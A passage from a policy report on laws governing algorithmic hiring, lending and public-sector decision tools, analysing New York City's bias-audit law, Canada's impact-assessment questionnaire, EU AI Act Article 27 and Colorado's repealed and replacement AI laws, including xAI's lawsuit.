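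The audit does not have to cover age, disability, pregnancy or religion. Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, according to Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*. The auditor must state how many applicants were left out because their race or sex was unknown.

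Employers must post a summary of the audit on their website. At least 10 business days before using the tool, they must also notify applicants who live in the city. An applicant can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it. Penalties range from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to Gibson Dunn (2023), and can build up daily.

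The law sets no passing score for the audit. An employer whose tool advances 60% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants can comply by publishing the ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023) confirms that no audit result requires the employer to act. Other laws still ban discrimination in hiring, including a city law enforced by a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights.

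### A search of 391 employers' websites

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, including 14 reports and 12 notices among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

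An employer with no published audit has not necessarily broken the law. It may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its software doesn't influence hiring decisions enough to be covered. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, keeping an unfavourable audit private or posting the audit where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Because outsiders don't know how many employers the law covers, they can count those that complied but not those that failed to.

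The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

Employers have a reason to keep poor results private. A published ratio could help the plaintiff in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost much more than the maximum penalty of $547,500 for a single violation that lasted all year. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. The researchers could not find out why, and the employer may simply have stopped using the tool.

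The sample leans towards professional jobs because most of its companies hire graduates of Cornell University. The search also came only a few months after the law took effect. A later, wider search lasting more than a year still found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue.

### What auditors reported

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including some who carried out the audits. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think it worked well. Several blamed its narrow scope, and those who knew how it was drafted said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of a covered tool. In public comments on the draft rules, civil society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves,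 but the city kept it.

Some auditors said that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. These accounts support the suspicion that published results are better than typical ones, but they come from a few people with a commercial interest in audits and cannot show how often clients withhold results.

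Auditors had difficulty getting data because employers are responsible for the audit but vendors usually hold the records. Non-disclosure agreements blocked some requests, and one auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The rules also give little guidance on which records to use. An auditor acting in bad faith could pick the records that gave the best results, much as a lender could test many models and report only the one that looked fairest.

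Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed this made bias impossible. The city forbids auditors to fill such gaps with estimates based on names, like those Upstart's monitor used, but interviewees said some auditors did so anyway. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men because about half the US population is male.

Auditors also disagreed about what independence required. Some refused to advise the companies they assessed, while others said working closely with a client produced better data and a better audit. A few early audits came from another department of the employer.

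### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the fullest analysis of the results in *Auditing the Audits*. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. A report can contain several audits because each audit covers one tool and one type of job. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

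In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. The earlier study's figure of about 2% is much lower partly because it is a share of individual ratios, and an audit contains many ratios. If every audit had 23 ratios, each with an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits would have at least one that did. The later study also covered more audits over a longer period.

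Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used what the rules call test data, which auditors may use when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that some test data had scores from a random number generator, and some produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Random scores will produce similar rates for all large groups whatever the real tool does, so an audit that uses them can't show whether the tool is biased.

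An audit based on real applicants may include other employers' applicants, because the rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a tool selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at a large employer, and 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at a small one. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's at the small employer is 0.6. In the pooled records, the tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women, so the small employer can publish a ratio of 0.96. Readers usually could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by the vendor HireVue appeared to include some of the same results.

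Many audits also lacked basic information or departed from the prescribed method. The law requires the date the employer first used the tool, but the researchers could not find one in 86% of audits. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible when each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. The auditors had used some other group for comparison. For two tools, including one that detects plagiarism, "selection" was an outcome applicants would want to avoid, so a high selection rate was bad for the group.

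### How missing demographic data change the result

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Impact ratios leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including them could change each ratio.

Suppose an audit lists 100 applicants from one group, of whom the tool selected 45. The highest selection rate for any group is 50%, so the reported ratio is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 belonged to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group's true selection rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 95/150, or 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27. In general, if a tool selected *s* of *n* known members of a group and *x* applicants are unknown, then

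*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. It makes the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to whichever group is being examined, which the researchers say is unlikely. They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. If the group in the example accounts for a fifth of known applicants, it gets 10 of the 50 unknown ones. Its selection rate is then between 45/110 and 55/110, and its ratio between 0.82 and 1.00. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%.

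Both percentages describe what the published figures fail to rule out, not how many tools are estimated to discriminate. People who decline to state their race may also differ from those who state it, which would make the milder assumption wrong too.

Auditors could narrow the range by counting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. They often already have this information, because the tool scored those applicants along with everyone else. If it selected 20 of the 50, the ratio is lowest when only the 30 rejected applicants belong to the group and highest when only the 20 selected ones do. The range shrinks from 0.6–1.27 to 0.69–1.08. The law does not require this count, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require it.

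### Weaknesses of the four-fifths rule as an audit standard

Readers naturally judge the ratios by the four-fifths rule, although Local Law 144 does not adopt it. One auditor wrote in its reports that a tool had "passed", even where demographic data were missing for most applicants. The rule works especially badly when an audit compares so many groups.

Each group is compared with the one that had the highest selection rate, which the auditor can identify only from the results. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that this undermines the statistics, because the usual method is to choose the groups to compare before looking at the data. Suppose a tool treats seven racial groups identically and selects half of each in the long run. With 50 applicants per group, chance alone will typically put the highest rate near 60% and the lowest near 40%, a ratio of about 0.68. With 1,000 applicants per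 group, the lowest ratio will typically be about 0.92. Some of the low ratios in the published audits may therefore be due to chance, particularly those for small groups.

The audits can also miss real disparities. For tools that score applicants, the city's formula compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers rarely interview everyone above it. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the audit ratio is 1.0. But if the top 200 applicants are 140 men and 60 women, and the employer interviews only those 200, the ratio for women is 6% divided by 14%, or 0.43.

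Hiring also takes place in stages, and the ratios from each stage multiply. If a CV screen, an online test and a video interview each have a ratio of 0.9 for the same group, each tool passes the threshold, but the group's overall ratio is 0.73. A program that picked applicants at random would also do well in an audit with enough people, even though it could not identify good workers.

### How the city enforced the law

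In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, the head of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination. She added that the administration in office when the law passed had provided no new resources for it (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The department had received few complaints and was taking what she called an "education-first approach".

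In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

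University researchers and civil liberties advocates had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the department took the 32 companies from those lists. Its check could therefore find flaws in published audits but not identify employers that had failed to publish a required one.

The city depended on complaints for those cases, but they seldom reached it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's general helpline, 75% of their calls never got to the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. Applicants who get no notice will rarely know that software was involved, so the low number of complaints doesn't show that employers were obeying the law.

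The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

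The department has since become more assertive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. Levine's strategy for AI stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

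As of December 2026, however, the city appears not to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144. The vendor's blog post refers to penalties in late 2025, but no official source seems to confirm them. The Comptroller's audit was still the main news about the law in the Washington Legal Foundation's (2026) August review of developments in employment law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has acted for job seekers in other ways, announcing that it won more than $2.2 million in civil penalties against an employment agency that charged illegal advance fees.

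### Faults that better enforcement would not correct

A determined regulator could fix some of these problems under the existing law by fining employers that leave out required dates, rejecting audits by an employer's own staff and demanding records from companies that claim an exemption. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to start investigations on its own, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

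Even perfect enforcement would not fix other problems, because the employers involved are obeying the rules. An employer can exempt a tool from the law by giving slightly more weight to an interview. It can publish pooled figures that hide its own results, or use test data if it has few real records. The median cut-off is part of the official formula. Above all, an employer can publish a very low ratio every year and change nothing. The vendor, usually the only party able to change the model, has no duties under the law.

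More enforcement could make the scope problem worse. Employers now have little reason to clarify whether the law covers their tools, because fines are unlikely. If that changes, an employer may either publish an audit or reduce its tool's official weight in hiring decisions until the law no longer applies. To prevent the second response, the city would have to change its definition of a covered tool.

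Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, that the regulator keep every audit in one public place, and that auditors report disparities at all possible cut-offs. Groves and colleagues would extend the duty to vendors and add impact assessments, which some other governments require. A pass mark would be harder to design, because a fixed minimum of 0.8 would punish small employers for chance results and give all employers another reason to choose favourable data.

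### Whether publication did any good

The published audits have had some value despite their faults. More than half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so not every employer hid unfavourable results. Outsiders could find the invented data and the shared results only because the reports were public. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that, because of the law, clients had documented their systems and discussed bias for the first time. One called the law a "first pancake", which always turns out badly but has to be made before the rest.

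There is little sign that publication helped applicants avoid biased tools, which was another of its aims. The students, despite their training, often failed to find the documents after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. None of the reports they found explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood a low ratio could not compare it with the ratio for human recruiters, since no law requires employers to publish those figures.

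One interviewee pointed out that lawyers could use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination case, but another thought most job seekers could not meet the burden of proof. The federal government has since retreated from disparate impact, which makes government action on such a ratio less likely. The plan to withdraw the federal hiring guidelines would not end the city's audits, because the city wrote the formula into its own rules.

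No study has shown whether the law changed who gets hired. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot tell whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Comparing audits over time does not answer the question. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier report. A ratio could also rise because the tool improved, the applicants changed or the auditor chose different records. A convincing test would compare hires by race and sex before and after July 2023, at employers that use covered tools and at similar employers that do not. The city collected no baseline hiring data, and the law does not require employers to report whom they hired.

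## Impact assessment laws in Canada, the EU and Colorado

The researchers who interviewed New York's auditors recommended that the city's law also require impact assessments, which are written reviews of a tool's likely harms and safeguards. Canada has required such assessments from federal departments since 2019. The European Union (EU) adopted a similar duty for public bodies, lenders and some insurers, then postponed it. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring assessments from private companies but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect.

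### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making came into force in April 2019 (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*). It applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive binds federal departments but not private lenders.

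Before launching such a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains how the scoring works.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
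| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The points for risk add up to a raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and level IV (very high) from 76% up.

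Suppose a department plans a model that ranks applicants for a hardship grant. The model scores 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 5 for the type of decision, 28 for impact and 30 for data. The total of 92 out of 169, or 54%, puts it at level III. If the department earns at least 62 points for mitigation, the score falls to 78.2, or 46%, and the model drops to level II. Otherwise it stays at level III.

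Staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for a protection it cannot confirm, but it can understate the risk when the question is about a risk. If the grant department could not answer questions that would have added 8 of its 92 points, its raw score would be 84, or just under 50%, and the model would be at level II without any deduction.

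The weights also limit how much the seriousness of a decision can affect the level. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is only level II. Few harmful systems would score so low on the other parts, but a department's answers about data can affect the level as much as its answers about what the decision does to people.

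### What a higher level requires

Projects at level II or above need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The type of review and the extent of human involvement in decisions depend on the level. The law firm Osler lists other requirements that may apply, including staff training, a backup plan for system failures, and approval by the department's most senior official or by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. Moving the grant model from level III to level II could therefore reduce the scrutiny it gets without changing the model.

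At every level, a department must also consult its lawyers before development begins, test and monitor the system's outcomes, and give people a way to challenge decisions. It must carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's standard method for considering how a policy affects different groups.

The questionnaire covers what the department has done to reduce bias in its data and how well the system works for people of different backgrounds. But the score depends on the department's answers, and the directive has no equivalent of New York's published impact ratios. Two departments could earn the same points for having a process to check their data, even if one had found a much larger disparity.

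Departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers match what they built. They must publish the final version in English and French on the government's open data site, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Because the published version is the later one, outsiders usually see the answers after the department has made its main design decisions.

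Kaye reports that by 2024 the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the national police force were among the agencies that had assessed their systems. Officials described the process as a work in progress and had repeatedly changed the questions and the scoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, written for a public consultation, listed peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. The secretariat both helps departments fill in the questionnaire and oversees their compliance.

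### The EU's assessment of fundamental rights

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in lending, hiring, welfare and policing. Article 27 requires some deployers (organisations that use these systems) to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use (European Commission, *Article 27*).

The duty in Article 27 covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, except when they use AI as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as power or water supply. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, as the law firm Freshfields explains. A private bank must therefore assess a model that scores loan applicants, and a city, as a public body, would have to assess a welfare model like Amsterdam's.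 A private manufacturer that uses software to choose its staff does not have to assess it under Article 27, although hiring software is also on the high-risk list.

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act (reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal as *Article 27*), the deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them, and describe the arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the national regulator, but Article 27 does not require it to publish them. It must update the assessment when it considers that any of the information has changed.

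Assessments could vary widely in quality. The hypothetical lender with the faulty label might write only that officers will see a default score for every application, and that the score could disadvantage people with irregular wages. A better assessment would compare late payments with actual losses in each group, which would show that the score overstates group B's risk. The listed items do not include a particular bias test or a maximum disparity. The quality of assessments will depend largely on the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must draw up for deployers, and on whether regulators ask for evidence. Deployers may reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already have to make.

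Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deployer Compliance Resource*, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for such systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The EU agreed on a delay in 2026, so there is no record yet of how lenders carry out these assessments or what regulators do with them.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado went further than Canada by regulating private companies. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. The National Law Review called it the first broad state law on private companies' use of AI. The list did not include bail, sentencing or parole.

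The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined its central term, "algorithmic discrimination", as any use of AI that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" against people with a protected trait. The definition covered disparate impact as well as disparate treatment, but only where other law already prohibited it. It excluded a company's tests of its own systems for discrimination. It also excluded the use of AI solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This second exception later featured in a lawsuit.

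Colorado's law required both developers and deployers of a system to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the steps a deployer could take to be presumed to have used reasonable care, including a risk management programme, an impact assessment and a yearly review to check that the system was not causing discrimination. The trade publication HR Dive reported that companies had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of modifying a system.

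The state could rebut the presumption. If a lender completed its assessment every year but never compared approval rates by group, even after several applicants had complained, the attorney general could argue that filling in the form was not reasonable care because the lender had ignored a warning. Neither Article 27 nor Canada's questionnaire contains a similar general duty to prevent discrimination, though other EU and Canadian laws prohibit it.

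A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. By itself, this rule could discourage companies from checking for discrimination, since a lender that never measures its approval rates is less likely to find any. The yearly review would have made it harder to avoid checking. Developers also had to report known or foreseeable risks to the attorney general and to the companies using their systems.

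Much of the evidence would have stayed confidential. Companies had to publish only a summary of the kinds of systems they used or sold and how they managed the risks. The attorney general could demand a developer's documents, but the public could not obtain them under the state's open records law. Banks counted as compliant if examiners already held them to suitable guidance on such systems, and insurers counted as compliant if they were subject to the state's own rules on algorithms.

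Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act on 17 May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. They could agree only to delay its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In March 2026 a state working group proposed a much narrower law based on transparency and notice.

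### xAI's lawsuit and the federal government

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026 to block the law. The company made four constitutional arguments in its complaint.

xAI's main argument against the Colorado law concerned free speech. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" that the First Amendment protects. It said the law would force it to alter its training data and the standing instructions it gives its models to suit the state's views. It also objected to the disclosures the law required. It further argued that the law regulated businesses outside Colorado and burdened trade between states, that key provisions were too vague, and that the law violated the constitutional guarantee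 of equal protection.

The free speech argument seems weaker for an estimate of whether someone will repay a loan than for a chatbot's answers. The 2024 law mostly exempted chatbots unless they played a substantial part in an important decision. But to qualify for the exemption, a chatbot needed a usage policy against generating "discriminatory or harmful" content, which gave xAI some basis for arguing that the state was regulating what its model could generate.

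The Justice Department joined the case later that month. It argued that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity (Justice Department, 2026). This was the first time the federal government had moved to invalidate a state AI law under Executive Order 14365, which President Trump issued in December 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* explains that the order sets out how the government will discourage, challenge and possibly override such laws.

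Colorado could answer that its definition covered only treatment or impact that was already unlawful, so the law did not create a new standard of equality. The exception for diversity was also narrower than the federal description suggests, because it covered expanding the pool of applicants, not choosing among them by race. The Justice Department could reply that a company afraid of liability might still choose a model because of its results by race. No court has decided between these arguments.

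The parties agreed to pause the case. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April, requires xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The attorney general may not investigate or prosecute alleged violations until the court decides on that request. The protection also covers conduct in the 14 days after the decision and any replacement law from the same legislative session.

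This could delay enforcement of the new law well beyond its start date of 1 January 2027. If the state adopted its rules on 15 December 2026, xAI would have until 12 January to file. If the court then ruled on 1 March, the attorney general could never pursue violations from the period up to 15 March.

### The two Colorado laws compared

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The idea predated the lawsuit, which probably added urgency. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* notes that the bill resembled the working group's proposal, which came out more than three weeks before xAI sued.

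Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", which includes scores and rankings as well as more complex AI.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after modifications | No |
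| Review for discrimination | Every year | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Public summary of systems in use | Yes | No |
| Tell people about the system | Yes | Yes, by a public notice if it is easy to find |
| Explain a bad outcome | Notice of specified items | Description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days |
| Let people correct their data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
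| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Include how it tested for discrimination | Cover uses, limits, types of training data and instructions |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct the fault |

The 60-day period does not apply to companies that knowingly or repeatedly break the law, and the provision expires in 2030.

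The new law gives individuals information about their own case but no longer requires anyone to check for differences between groups. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant partly because of a low score based on her college and graduation date. She can find out that a score was used, ask where the data came from, correct the date if it is wrong and request a human review. But she won't learn whether the lender approves one group at half the rate of another, and the lender may not know either.

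Human review could help if the reviewer takes it seriously. The law requires the reviewer to have training, consider the main evidence, have the power to change the decision and "not default to the system output". But a reviewer who sees one file at a time may find every refusal reasonable and miss a pattern that appears only across thousands of files.

The new law covers much less of health care than the old one. It exempts most Colorado hospitals, health insurers and their contractors from its main duties, except for employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology, and more information when a system decides who gets financial help. A hospital could therefore use a model like Impact Pro, which predicted cost instead of medical need, without assessing it or telling a particular patient about the result. Medical devices under federal oversight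 are also exempt. Insurers that follow an existing state law on algorithms and unfair discrimination count as compliant with the new law, and lenders can combine the new notices with those they already send under federal credit law.

People can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's civil rights laws after the repeal. Under the new act, a court should divide fault between developer and deployer according to their share of the blame. The act also cancels contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discriminatory acts. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of this provision. New York's audit law places no duties on vendors, so on this point Colorado puts more pressure on the companies that build the models.

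Enforcement may be modest. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. From 2028 to 2029, while the provision on correcting violations is in force, the attorney general must report each January how many cases the office brought and how often companies failed to correct a violation in time. New York's regulator had no similar reporting duty.

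### The dispute over the new rules

Colorado's attorney general must write rules on what companies have to tell people after a bad outcome and on the rights to correction and human review. The attorney general may also write rules on what it means for a system to "materially influence" a decision. The act covers any output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A hiring score that counts for less than an interview can fall outside New York's law, but it could still fall under Colorado's, which does not require the score to outweigh other factors.

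Colorado's draft rules of 6 October 2026 would presume that an automated system's output influenced a decision whenever the decision maker looked at an output about a person and then reached a result consistent with it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation.

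Suppose a loan officer refuses 90 applicants whose scores weighed against approval. The draft would presume that the score influenced all 90 refusals. If the officer would have refused 60 of them anyway, the presumption is wrong in two-thirds of the cases. But an applicant cannot prove what the officer would have done without the score, while the lender has the files and can question the officer. The draft lets the lender rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. This division of the burden seems reasonable, although the Chamber argues that it removes part of the incentive to use human reviewers.

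The Chamber also opposed a requirement to name the sources of personal data, such as particular data brokers. It said that companies with many suppliers could not trace every source and should be able to list categories instead. But a rejected applicant can do little with the knowledge that an error came from "public records". The Chamber's complaint is stronger where complying with the draft depends on a company knowing where its supplier's own suppliers got their data. The Chamber also asked the state not to make companies disclose a person's actual score, since people might use scores to work out how a fraud or credit model works.

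Businesses also wanted at least 12 months to comply once the rules were final. The attorney general's office replied that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that this statement does not bind the office later.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the draft rules a positive step but said they still gave deployers ways to evade responsibility. Colorado held its public hearing on 26 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

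### Whether assessments change what organisations do

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst described two purposes of impact assessments in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). They can make developers think about harm while they can still change the design, and they can leave a record for regulators, courts and researchers. Selbst warned that companies know far more about their systems than regulators do and will interpret the rules to suit their own interests and habits. He thought the record could be useful even if the assessment did not change the product.

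Canada's process suits both purposes better than the other laws do, because departments start it during design and publish the result. But evidence that it works is limited, because outsiders can read in a published questionnaire what a department says it did, but not what the system would have looked like without the assessment. Amsterdam's experience suggests that early thought alone is not enough, since most of the city's reviews approved a model that failed in a live pilot.

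Colorado's repeal reduces the records that companies must keep. They still have to keep documents for three years to prove compliance, but the statute's examples are version numbers, change logs and notes on steps taken to reduce problems. A person suing a lender for discrimination could ask for these files. Under the old law, the lender would also have had to review its system for discrimination every year, and those reviews would have been much more useful evidence for either side.

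A deeper objection is that the organisation making the assessment decides what counts as harm. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that people construct "impacts" to measure and manage harm. Assessors may choose impacts that are easy to record but only loosely related to the harm people suffer. In this report's terms, the impact is an outcome proxy for the harm, and it can fail in the same way medical cost failed as a proxy for need.

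The objection applies differently to each law. Canada's government wrote the questions, so a department cannot leave out a category of harm, but the department answers them itself. It can also get the 15% deduction with no points for consultation, because the deduction requires 62 points and safeguards alone can provide 67. Article 27 of the EU AI Act leaves the deployer to identify the specific risks, which gives a bank more freedom to overlook an inconvenient one. The objection applied least to Colorado's 2024 law, because it tied the harm to existing discrimination law and let the attorney general dispute a company's view of reasonable care.

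Critics also say that paperwork replaces change. Under New York's law, an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, and Article 27 sets no threshold at which a lender must stop using one. In Canada the answers do have consequences, since a higher level brings more review and may require senior approval. But this gives departments a reason to prefer answers that keep the score down, and the rule on unknown answers makes that easier. Checking the answers against test results, as an outside auditor would, should reduce the problem.

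The cost to small firms is hard to judge because nobody has published good figures. The Chamber complained that Colorado had not estimated what its rules would cost, although state law lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of a proposed rule's publication. Repealing the assessments removed what was probably the most expensive duty, but the new law applies to companies of every size and to non-profit organisations (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover only businesses that have roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their money from personal data. Canada's directive binds government departments, so it provides no evidence about costs to small firms.

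The Justice Department's objection would apply even to a cheap and accurate assessment. If a state may not require companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, it could have trouble requiring them to look for it as a first step. The argument is consistent with the federal retreat from disparate impact in lending and employment. Comparing approval rates by race, as Upstart's monitor did, does not in itself treat any applicant differently, but a company that changes its model because of the results faces a harder legal problem.

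The Colorado case may never settle that issue. The new law dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exception for diversity, which were the federal government's two targets. It also made the chatbot exemption depend on a policy against using chatbots' output in important decisions, rather than on what they may generate. If xAI continues its case, it will probably have to focus on the remaining notices and other disclosures.
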